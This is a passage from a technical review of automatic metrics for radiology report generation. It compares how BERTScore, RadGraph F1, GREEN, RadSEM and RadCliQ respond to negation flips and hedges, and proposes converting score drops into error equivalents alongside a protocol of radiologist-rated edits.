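BERTScore rated a wrong location (0.99) above a filler word replaced with a placeholder (0.97), perhaps because the placeholder was unusual. But the placeholder doesn't explain why the wrong location scored almost as high as an exact copy.

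RadGraph F1 ranked the edits correctly, scoring a wrong location 0.04 lower than a changed filler word and a wrong severity 0.05 lower than a changed filler word. The 0.03 drop for the filler word is surprising, because words such as "the" are not entities and removing one shouldn't change the graph. The placeholder probably made the parser label some of the surrounding words differently.

The last row of the table is relevant to negation because normal reports consist largely of statements that findings are absent. Two normal reports can list different absent findings, or describe the same ones in different words, without disagreeing about the patient. RadGraph F1 averaged 0.23 for such pairs and 0.93 for reports with a wrong location. The harmless differences lowered the score eleven times as much as the error did, mainly because they changed far more text.

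Dawidowicz and colleagues built the test alongside VLScore, their own metric, which uses the image as well as the two reports. VLScore averaged 0.91 for the filler words, 0.72 for wrong locations and 0.79 for wrong severities, a much clearer separation than with any of the older scores. It is unknown whether VLScore would separate a negation flip from a control equally well.

### One error, then several

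A score that measures errors should keep falling as a tester adds more errors. Sharma and colleagues tested this on chest CT reports from CT-RATE, a public collection. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model insert the errors, mostly wrong sides and changed negations, and scored each edited report against its original. The table shows how far the average scores fell.

| Score | One error | Two errors | Multiple errors |
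|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Not stated | Not stated | About 0.02 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.397 |
| GREEN | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.605 |

BERTScore hardly changed even with multiple errors. RadGraph F1 and GREEN fell much further, but "multiple" doesn't specify a number, so the last column can't be converted into a drop per error. If each further error lowered RadGraph F1 about as much as the first two did, a drop of 0.397 would mean about five errors.

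The drop of 0.089 for one error is also too large for a minimal edit, which would typically lower RadGraph F1 by about 0.02 to 0.04 in an average chest X-ray report. CT reports are generally longer, so a minimal edit should lower the score even less. The Llama model probably changed more than one word per error or rephrased surrounding text. Sharma and colleagues did not independently validate the edits, so the published results can't show which happened.

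The test also lacks a harmless edit to the same reports. Sharma and colleagues had the model rephrase reports, but these were drafts from seven report generators, scored against the references before and after rephrasing. RadGraph F1 changed by between -42% and +69%, depending on the generator. These changes are relative to scores that were already far from perfect, whereas the error test measured drops from an exact match, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of harm.

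Clinical experts also rated 175 drafts on which the metrics disagreed most. GREEN had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.70), followed by RadGraph F1 (0.53). BERTScore and the word-overlap scores had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. This supports the order in the table, but the experts rated whole drafts rather than the inserted errors.

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, first released in April 2026, tested whether language models could count inserted errors. GPT-4.1 introduced 2,064 false-finding errors and 2,130 missing-finding errors into reports covering several types of scan. An expert read 100 of the edited reports and found 6 implausible, a rate similar to that in the sample Lu and colleagues reviewed, where 7% of pairs were faulty.

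GPT-4.1 mini then acted as the judge, with three sets of instructions. The tau between the number of errors inserted and the number it found was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones. All the judges in the study undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one.

Agreement was lower on drafts from real generators. On the reports that Xu and colleagues had radiologists annotate, the judges' counts for the same two categories had a tau of only 0.52 to 0.59 with the radiologists' counts. Inserted errors may be easier to find, but the difference could also come from disagreement among the radiologists, which doesn't affect tests where the tester sets the number of errors.

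This study provides little evidence about negation. A false finding could be a denial with its "no" removed or an entirely new sentence, and the results combine the two. A missing finding is an omission, whereas changing a finding from present to absent leaves a false denial in the text, which a judge might detect more easily. The study tested only language models, so it has no results for BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert F1 or RadGraph F1.

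### RadSEM's rule against contradictory matches

Yang and colleagues designed the RadSEM score to prevent a reversed finding from earning credit for its similar wording. GPT-5 first rewrites each report as a list of short sentences with one finding each. It then pairs sentences from the two lists that describe the same finding, but it is not allowed to pair statements that cannot both be true of the same patient at the same time. "No effusion" therefore can't match "effusion", and "normal" can't match "abnormal". Each of these sentences counts as an error unless it matches another sentence.

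A fixed formula then calculates the score from the matches:

$$\text{RadSEM} = 0.9\,F_{\text{abnormal}} + 0.1\,F_{\text{normal}}, \qquad F = \frac{2M}{2M+U}$$

*M* is the credit for matched findings, and *U* is the number of unmatched findings across both reports. A match gets full credit if the findings are equivalent. A match between abnormal findings gets 0.75 if the two sentences share only some of the details and 0.5 if they share none. Details include size, severity and words that express uncertainty.

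The calculation applies the rule to the running example, counting each of the example's four sentences as one finding and assuming that GPT-5 makes no mistakes.

| Change to the reference report | *F* for abnormal findings | *F* for normal findings | RadSEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: "no" becomes "a" | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Control C: "mildly" becomes "slightly" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
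| "There is no pneumothorax." deleted | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| "a small left pleural effusion" becomes "no left pleural effusion" | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| "There is a small left pleural effusion." deleted | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Edit A lowers the score by 0.21 and Control C doesn't lower it. RadSEM also penalises a false denial slightly more than an omission, because the denial adds an unmatched normal finding. Edit B lowers the score by only 0.02. The hedged effusion still matches the original one, since a possible effusion may be present. Every finding therefore has a match, which would make *F* equal 1 even though one detail differs, so a further rule makes a small deduction for the difference.

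RadSEM still dilutes errors in long reports. In an example from the paper, a chest X-ray report falsely denies two abnormalities, a curved spine and a prominent aorta, but scores 0.814. One reason is that RadSEM splits findings in paired organs by side, so two kinds of shadow in both lungs count as four matched findings. If each kind counted once, *F* for abnormal findings would fall from 0.80 to 0.67.

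### Five levels of corruption and 599 pairs of opposites

Yang and colleagues tested RadSEM on 2,448 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from one hospital, translated into English. GPT-5 helped to produce five versions of each:

- level 1 only changes the wording;
- level 2 turns one abnormal finding into a normal one;
- level 3 does this to two abnormal findings;
- level 4 does it to all of them;
- level 5 reverses every finding, normal and abnormal.

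Each level also includes random synonyms, so even the harmless version differs from the original in wording. This makes level 1 a reasonable control for level 2, although the synonyms in the two versions may differ. A good metric should give a lower score at each successive level.

The second test reused the synonym and antonym rewrites from *RaTEScore*. A metric passed if it scored the synonym rewrite higher than the antonym rewrite. The table gives the results of both tests.

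| Score | Neighbouring levels in the right order | All five levels in the right order | Same meaning rated above opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 63.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| BLEU-2 | 64.2% | 10.7% | 51.3% |
| BLEU-4 | 60.9% | 8.0% | 48.9% |
| RaTEScore | 70.5% | 22.4% | 62.4% |
| GREEN | 55.7% | 5.3% | 98.0% |
| RadSEM | 95.0% | 81.9% | 99.7% |

RadSEM rated 597 of the 599 sets correctly. BLEU did about as well as guessing, which would give 50% without ties. ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, which are also based on word overlap, did no better, with results between 41.6% and 52.4%. They put all five levels in order for at most 6.7% of reports. Yang and colleagues did not test BERTScore, CheXbert F1 or RadGraph F1.

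BLEU-1 rated level 5 above level 4 in 65% of reports, although level 5 contains all the false denials of level 4 and adds false findings. It did better on the earlier levels. Its average over all four steps between the five levels was 63.4%, so it must have ordered the first three steps correctly in at least 73% of cases on average.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure at the last step to the abnormal words that level 5 brings back, which overlap with the reference. The editing rules probably contributed too, because level 4 drops details that don't fit a normal finding, whereas level 5 has to keep the details of every sentence it reverses. For example, "no mild scoliosis" shares more words with "mild scoliosis" than "the spine is straight" does.

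RaTEScore's result is more surprising, because its designers intended it to detect negation. It sorts the terms it extracts into five types, including one for absent abnormalities and one for absent diseases. It then matches each term to the most similarly named term in the other report, whatever its type. If the types differ, it multiplies the similarity by a penalty *p*, which its designers fitted to human ratings.

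A reversed effusion therefore still has a perfect name match and scores *p*. A synonym has the right type but a less similar name, so if *p* were 0.7 and the synonym's similarity 0.6, the reversed finding would score higher than the correct one. RadSEM avoids this by giving no credit to a contradiction, however similar the words.

RadSEM's lead on the five levels is probably inflated, as its designers partly acknowledge. They made the levels by editing lists of single findings, and RadSEM also represents a report as a list of single findings. GPT-5 helped write the test reports and did the matching for RadSEM, so its typical phrasing may have made the matching easier. The synonym and antonym rewrites are a fairer test because another team produced them with a different model, and RadSEM also did well on them. But GREEN, which has no explicit rule against contradictions, came within ten sets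 of RadSEM.

The tests also don't show how much the rule against contradictory matches contributes. Yang and colleagues compared RadSEM with a variant that matches sentences more restrictively, and the share of reports with all five levels in order fell from 81.9% to 67.2%. Both versions apply the rule, so measuring its effect would require a version without it.

### Edit size, report length and baseline

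GREEN rated the correct rewrite higher in 98% of the 599 sets but rated level 1 above level 2 in only 54% of reports. Text length explains much of this gap. The rewrites are mostly single sentences, so a reversed meaning affects most of what GREEN compares. At level 2, one finding changes in a report with at least three abnormal findings and often many normal ones.

Ties also lowered GREEN's result, because Yang and colleagues counted them as failures. Over all pairs of levels, GREEN's accuracy was 66.0% with half credit for ties. Without ties, that would imply a tau of 0.32, but its reported tau is 0.525, so it probably gave many pairs the same score. Giving a harmless rewording and a false denial the same score is still a failure, but a less serious one than scoring the false denial higher.

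The CT test is consistent with this. A single error lowered GREEN by 0.081 on average, but Sharma and colleagues had no harmless edit to compare it with. If rewording alone lowered GREEN by a similar amount, the score could fall after every error and still fail to distinguish level 1 from level 2.

The amount of changed text also explains why BLEU did better on the first levels of corruption than on the rewrites. Each of the first three steps replaces more of the original report, so BLEU tends to fall whether or not it detects the clinical change. A synonym rewrite can change as many words as an antonym rewrite, or more, in which case BLEU's word matching doesn't favor the correct rewrite.

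Much of the disagreement between BERTScore results comes from differences in scale. Reversing negations in the spine reports lowered the score by 6.6%, while multiple errors in CT reports lowered it by 0.02. The supplement by Palau and colleagues describes a scale on which an exact copy scores 100 and random words from other reports score 0. If the percentages use that scale, and random words have a raw BERTScore of about 0.83 (the baseline in the translation example), the 6.6% drop is only 0.011 in raw terms.

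The paper doesn't specify which scale the percentages use, but raw scores would be implausible. On that scale, a reference with reversed negations would score about 0.934, while the best generator's drafts averaged 0.916 on the free-text reports despite sharing few words with the references. Even MAIRA-2, which was designed for chest X-rays, averaged 0.897, and its published example for a spine MRI begins by describing clear lungs. If unrelated text gets raw scores that high, an almost identical report should lose much less than 0.066.

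Dawidowicz and colleagues probably used rescaled scores too, since their average of 0.51 for two normal reports is very low for a raw BERTScore. If they used the same baseline, their drop of 0.01 for a wrong location would be about 0.002 on the raw scale. The three studies therefore agree more closely than they appear to. BERTScore changes very little after a clinical error, and the size of the published change depends mostly on the scale used.

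The tests also reverse findings in different directions. The rules for the spine reports remove negations, so they create false findings. In the test by Yang and colleagues, levels 2 to 4 create only false denials. False findings appear only at level 5, where everything else changes too. Neither test compares the two directions in the same reports. Yang and colleagues also excluded reports with fewer than three abnormal findings, so their results don't cover normal reports, where a single false finding matters most.

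### The lack of tests for hedges

None of these tests isolates a change in certainty. An antonym rewrite might change "likely" to "unlikely" along with everything else, but the published results don't separate such cases. ReEvalMed does have a separate set for uncertainty, but it contains only twenty pairs.

The newer scores also have few ways to detect a hedge. None of RaTEScore's five types is for uncertain findings, so "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can receive the same type. RadSEM treats uncertainty as a detail, like size, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that implementations may interpret hedging differently. RadSEM's good results on reversed findings are therefore no reason to expect good results on hedges.

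A larger test would be fairly easy to build from existing rules. The program by Palau and colleagues already replaces "compatible with" with "consistent with", which leaves the certainty about the same. Replacing the same phrase with "possibly representing" in the same reports would lower the certainty and still change only two words. The first edit would be the control for the second. A clinician would still have to judge which weakened findings could change a patient's care.

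## Converting a score drop into radiologist-counted errors

Suppose that deleting a "no" from a report lowers one metric's score by 0.02 and another's by 0.10. The second metric may be more sensitive to the error, or it may only have a wider scale. Rescaling BERTScore, for example, makes every drop about six times larger but doesn't make the metric better at detecting errors.

Dividing each drop by the difference between the scores of a perfect report and an empty one doesn't solve this, because empty reports score so differently across metrics. Schwartz and colleagues compared an empty report with a MAIRA-2 draft for each of 150 studies. Counting ties as half, the empty report scored higher in 90.7% of studies on BERTScore and 1.0% on BLEU-4.

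A tester would do better to subtract the control's drop, count how many pairs the score ranks correctly, or convert the drop into a number of errors.

### The extra drop and the share of pairs in the right order

For Edit A against Control C, the extra drop due to harm (the harmful edit's drop minus its control's) was 0 on BLEU-2, 0.20 on CheXbert F1 and -0.08 on RadGraph F1. The signs show that only CheXbert F1 penalized the harmful edit more than its control. The sizes can't be compared across scores, because each score has its own units. An average of extra drops can also depend mostly on a few short reports, where changing one word moves the score a lot.

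Counting pairs avoids both problems. The tester calculates the share of reports whose harmful version scores below its control. Rescaling a score can't change this share, so 80% means the same for BERTScore as for CheXbert F1. But the share ignores the size of the drop. A metric that scored every negation flip 0.0001 below its control would get 100%, even though ordinary differences in wording between drafts would change its score by much more than that.

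The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted. Schwartz and colleagues report 73.1% agreement for RadRef, their own score, but that figure excludes ties, and RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the ReXVal pairs from the same study. With half credit for ties, agreement was 64.3%.

Perturbation tests can produce far more ties than that. BLEU-2 gives Edit A and Control C exactly the same score, and CheXbert F1 ties whenever neither edit changes a label. A metric that tied on 95 of 100 pairs and got the other five right would get 100% if ties were excluded and 52.5% if each tie counted as half right. Publishing the number of right, wrong and tied pairs is safest.

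### Error equivalents

Neither method shows whether a drop is large enough for the error that caused it. To judge this, the tester needs to know how much a score usually falls when a report contains one more significant error. The tester can estimate this from ReXVal, since Yu and colleagues released every radiologist's error count for every candidate report. Dividing an edit's drop by the usual drop per error gives what could be called the edit's error equivalent. This conversion is a proposal, and no published study of these scores appears to use it.

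The estimate should come from candidates for the same study, because pooling all 200 would mix the effect of errors with that of report length. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the score of candidate *j* in study *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ for the average number of significant errors that the radiologists counted in it. A bar marks the average over the study's candidates. The loss per error is then

$$b = -\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(e_{ij}-\bar e_i)(s_{ij}-\bar s_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(e_{ij}-\bar e_i)^2}, \qquad \text{error equivalent} = \frac{\text{drop}}{b}$$

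The next table has two invented studies with four candidates each.

| Study (illustrative) | Significant errors | Scores | Loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.80, 0.65, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.10 |

Together the two studies give a *b* of 0.125. Fitting one line through all eight candidates, regardless of study, would give a loss of 0.15 per error, because the hard study has more errors and lower scores throughout.

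Suppose, for illustration, that the true values of *b* were 0.125 for RadGraph F1, 0.10 for CheXbert F1 and 0.01 for raw BERTScore. The drops below are the ones calculated earlier for the running example, with a similarity of 0.8 between the swapped words for BERTScore.

| Score | Assumed loss per error | Edit A, in errors | Control C, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
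| CheXbert F1 on presence | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If radiologists would count the false pneumothorax as one significant error, a good metric should give an error equivalent of about 1 for Edit A and 0 for Control C. With these values, RadGraph F1 would penalise the false pneumothorax less than half as much as an ordinary error, and the harmless synonym slightly more than an ordinary error. BERTScore would look almost perfect on Edit A alone. Only the control shows that it reacts to any changed word, so an error equivalent is of little use without a control.

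The table leaves out BLEU because the conversion only makes sense for a score whose *b* is clearly above zero. Among candidate reports for the same ReXVal study, BLEU-4 tended to be slightly higher for the ones with more errors, so its *b* could be close to zero or negative. Dividing a score drop by a tiny *b* gives an enormous number of errors, and dividing by a negative *b* gives a meaningless negative count.

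ReXVal's retrieval method also distorts *b*, because each score is inflated for the candidates retrieved with it. A tester could leave those candidates out when estimating *b* for that score. The estimate would be less biased but also less precise, because it would use 150 candidates instead of 200.

### RadCliQ

RadCliQ, the composite score built on the ReXVal ratings, already expresses its result as a number of errors. Yu and colleagues used linear regression to predict the radiologists' average count from other scores. In the version they described in 2022, the inputs were BLEU-2 and RadGraph F1:

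$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\,z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

Each *z* is a score minus its mean over the 200 candidates, divided by its standard deviation. A candidate with average scores is predicted to have 1.642 errors, and a BLEU-2 score one standard deviation higher lowers the prediction by 0.559. The prediction covers all errors, including insignificant ones, so it was not meant to measure severity.

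The formula accounts for 42.3% of the variation in the counts. Its tau with the total number of errors was 0.522, compared with 0.500 for BERTScore alone. Even this small difference overstates the formula's advantage, since the researchers apparently calculated its tau on the same 200 candidates they used to fit it.

RadCliQ has since changed, and the version in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* adds BERTScore and CheXbert vector similarity. The group's software account, rajpurkarlab (2023), switched its public code to RadCliQ-v1 in May 2023. *ReXrank metric*, the documentation for a scoring package that includes this code, lists a file of weights for v1 and a separate scaling file for the older v0. The v0 file uses min-max scaling, which depends on the smallest and largest scores. The coefficients above need scores scaled by mean and standard deviation,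 so they are incompatible with that file.

Only the 2022 formula is simple enough to apply to the running example by hand, because CheXbert vector similarity requires the CheXbert model. The formula uses the averaged RadGraph F1 with the strict matching rule, so the values calculated earlier apply. The published description omits the means and standard deviations. The means cancel out when the tester compares an edited report with an exact copy, and the table assumes an illustrative standard deviation of 0.25 for both scores.

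| Change to the reference report | Drop in BLEU-2 | Drop in RadGraph F1 | Added errors predicted by RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: "no" becomes "a" | 0.074 | 0.050 | 0.27 |
| Control C: "mildly" becomes "slightly" | 0.074 | 0.133 | 0.45 |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted | 0.071 | 0.267 | 0.72 |
| "also" inserted | 0.071 | 0 | 0.16 |

RadCliQ scores the harmless synonym as worse than the false pneumothorax. The two edits lower BLEU-2 equally, so the difference comes entirely from RadGraph F1, which ranks them in the wrong order. This result doesn't depend on the assumed standard deviation of 0.25. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the synonym always adds at least 0.09 more predicted errors than the false pneumothorax.

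The predictions are also doubtful near a perfect match. If both scores had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula would predict -0.53 errors for an exact copy of the reference and -0.26 for the copy with a false pneumothorax. A linear formula can produce negative counts. In *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation*, Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate the two-score RadCliQ on pairs of similar reports. Two of their models typically gave values between -3.5 and 0.5. Such values can rank reports, but they can't be read as numbers of errors. The imitations also followed BLEU-2 closely, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 on the test pairs, so they probably share its insensitivity to which word has changed.

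RadCliQ predicted only 5.5% fewer errors for the best of five report generators than for a program that returned random reports. Either that generator was barely better than chance, or RadCliQ's formula understates differences between reports that are far from the reference.

RadCliQ and the error equivalent can give very different answers from the same data. RadCliQ predicts errors from scores, whereas the error equivalent divides a score drop by *b*, which measures how scores change with errors. If a score's correlation with the error count is -0.5, the error equivalent is four times the number of errors given by a regression like RadCliQ's. The regression gives smaller numbers because a score that predicts poorly should move the estimate only a little from the average. The error equivalent is the more natural choice for judging an edit, since the tester already knows the error and wants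 to compare its penalty with the usual one.

### Limits of the conversion

The main weakness of both conversions is that ReXVal contains nothing like a one-word edit. Over the whole test set, the reports retrieved with RadGraph F1 averaged a RadGraph F1 of 0.677. That is 0.323 below a perfect match, more than six times the drop after Edit A. A loss per error measured that far below a perfect match may not apply to scores close to 1.

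*b* could be biased in either direction. An error in a retrieved report often comes with a whole extra or missing sentence, which makes *b* larger than the loss from a single wrong word. But the wording around the error already differs from the reference, so a further wrong word can break fewer matches, which makes *b* smaller, at least for a score like BLEU. It is hard to say which effect is larger without measuring *b* on edited reports.

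The conversion also depends on report length. With the same illustrative *b* of 0.125 for RadGraph F1, a single negation flip converts to 0.40 errors in the 21-word example but only 0.14 in a report of average size, although the false finding is the same. A *b* estimated from ReXVal's impressions is therefore a poor match for long findings sections.

For hedges, the result has no clear meaning because ReXVal has no category for them. A tester can divide the drop after Edit B by *b*, but it is unclear whether the right answer is 0, 1 or something in between. A newer score won't necessarily help. RadRef, for example, treats "possible effusion" as a statement that an effusion is present, so Edit B should not change its score.

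Averaging the counts also hides disagreement between the radiologists, and random disagreement makes *b* too small. At a reliability of 0.84, the value estimated earlier for significant false findings, *b* would be about 84% of its true size and every error equivalent would be 19% too high. Reliability within a study is probably lower, because much of the variation in counts comes from differences between easy and hard cases.

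Some of the disagreement may be systematic, with one radiologist counting almost every discrepancy as significant and another counting only the dangerous ones. The released file can be used to estimate *b* separately for each of the six radiologists. If the values ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, for example, the 0.05 drop after Edit A would correspond to between 0.25 and 0.63 errors. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing a single number based on the average.

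Disagreement between radiologists also limits how we can interpret a share of correctly ordered pairs when the order comes from their error counts. In the reader study by Schwartz and colleagues, the second reader's counts of false findings matched the first reader's ordering of drafts 71.0% of the time, but the first reader's counts matched the second reader's ordering only 57.5% of the time. Ties in the predicting reader's counts earned half credit, which lowers both figures. CRIMSON agreed with the two readers 75.8% and 76.0% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. Radiologists should agree more often when comparing a planted error with a matched control, but their agreement may still not reach 100%.

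### How many pairs a test needs

A score that ignores clinical meaning would still put about half the pairs in the right order. The sign test gives the probability, *p*, that guessing would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. For nine right out of ten, and for eight right out of ten, it is

$$p = \frac{2(10+1)}{2^{10}} = 0.021, \qquad p = \frac{2(45+10+1)}{2^{10}} = 0.109$$

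There are 45 ways to get exactly eight of the ten pairs right, 10 ways to get nine right and 1 way to get all ten right. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the result is therefore significant only if at least nine pairs are in the right order. Tied pairs don't count towards the ten.

The next table gives the smallest significant result for several test sizes, and the chance that a score would reach it if its true rate of ordering pairs correctly were 80% or 60%.

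| Untied pairs | Right order needed | *p* | Chance of reaching it at 80% | Chance of reaching it at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 80% | 13% |
| 50 | 33 | 0.033 | 99% | 24% |
| 100 | 61 | 0.035 | Over 99% | 46% |

With ten pairs, a sign test would usually fail to show that a score is better than chance, even if the score is right 80% of the time. ReEvalMed's groups for negation and uncertainty are this small, although the sign test doesn't apply to them directly because the edits aren't matched. Fifty pairs are plenty to detect a good score, but one that only slightly favors the safer report can go undetected even with a hundred.

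These figures assume independent pairs. Five negation flips in each of 20 reports give 100 pairs, but flips in the same report share its length, style and vocabulary, so their effects on a score are likely to be similar. If results within a report correlate at 0.5, the 100 pairs carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Resampling by report accounts for this. The program draws 20 reports at random from the 20, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the edits and controls of each report it draws. It then recalculates the share of pairs in the right order. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Schwartz and colleagues resampled studies in the same way, using 2,000 resamples. Because some of their patients had more than one study, they also resampled by patient, which multiplied the interval widths by 0.91 to 1.14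 and changed no conclusions.

For an error equivalent, each round should also resample the ReXVal studies and recalculate *b*. Otherwise the interval would leave out the uncertainty in *b*, which is estimated from only 50 studies.

Resampling fails in very small tests. If a score is right on all ten of ten pairs, every resample is 100% right, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. An exact binomial interval for the same result runs from 69% to 100%, which reflects the uncertainty of a ten-pair test much better.

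### A protocol with radiologist-rated edits

Most of these limits come from borrowing severity judgments that radiologists made about other reports. Asking radiologists to rate the edited reports themselves would remove the need to borrow. A workable version could look like this:

1. Choose 100 reports from different patients, each with one explicitly absent finding and one definitely present finding. Include short and long reports, and both findings sections and impressions.
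2. Make five versions of each report: a negation flip, a control for the flip, an inserted hedge, a control for the hedge, and an unedited copy. Flip an absent finding in half the reports and a present one in the other half. Let a rule propose each edit, and have a person check the whole text for contradictions and broken grammar.
3. Give three radiologists the indication, the reference report and one version at a time, in random order. Don't tell them which kind of edit it contains. Keep versions of the same report in separate sessions, because seeing them together would reveal the edit.
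4. Ask each radiologist to mark the words that differ in meaning, state whether the difference concerns presence or certainty, and grade its likely effect on care from 0 (none) to 3 (urgent harm).
5. Fix the settings of every score before calculating any results, and publish them with the word-by-word record of each edit.
6. Report the extra drop, the counts of right, wrong and tied pairs, and the average drop at each severity grade. Keep hedges separate from flips, and false findings separate from false denials. Resample by report.

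The unedited copies are a way to check the raters, because a radiologist who finds errors in a report identical to the reference is either inattentive or expecting errors everywhere. The grades for the controls are just as important, because a control that two of the three radiologists consider harmful can't serve as one. The analysis should use the radiologists' grades instead of the tester's intentions, and report results for the disputed pairs separately instead of dropping them.

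If radiologists grade each edit on its own, the tester can measure directly how much a score falls for each step in severity. That value would replace ReXVal's *b*, and it would come from reports as close to the reference as the edited reports being judged. Hedges would also have grades to compare score drops against, which they now lack.

The protocol needs three readings of each of 500 versions, or 1,500 readings. ReXVal took 1,200, so a research group has already managed work on this scale. An extension could make the same edits in machine-written drafts that report the finding correctly, because edits to copies of the reference overstate how much some scores change.

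None of the studies found so far has done all of this. Calamida and colleagues had two radiologists annotate 100 reports by comparing generated reports with their references, but planted no edits. For ReEvalMed, clinicians graded individual edits, including hedges, but without matched controls. Corbière and colleagues came closest in how they collected ratings. Their two radiologists read edited CT reports blind, but each report had up to seven planted errors and no matched control. With one edit per version and a matched control, their study would cover most of the protocol above.
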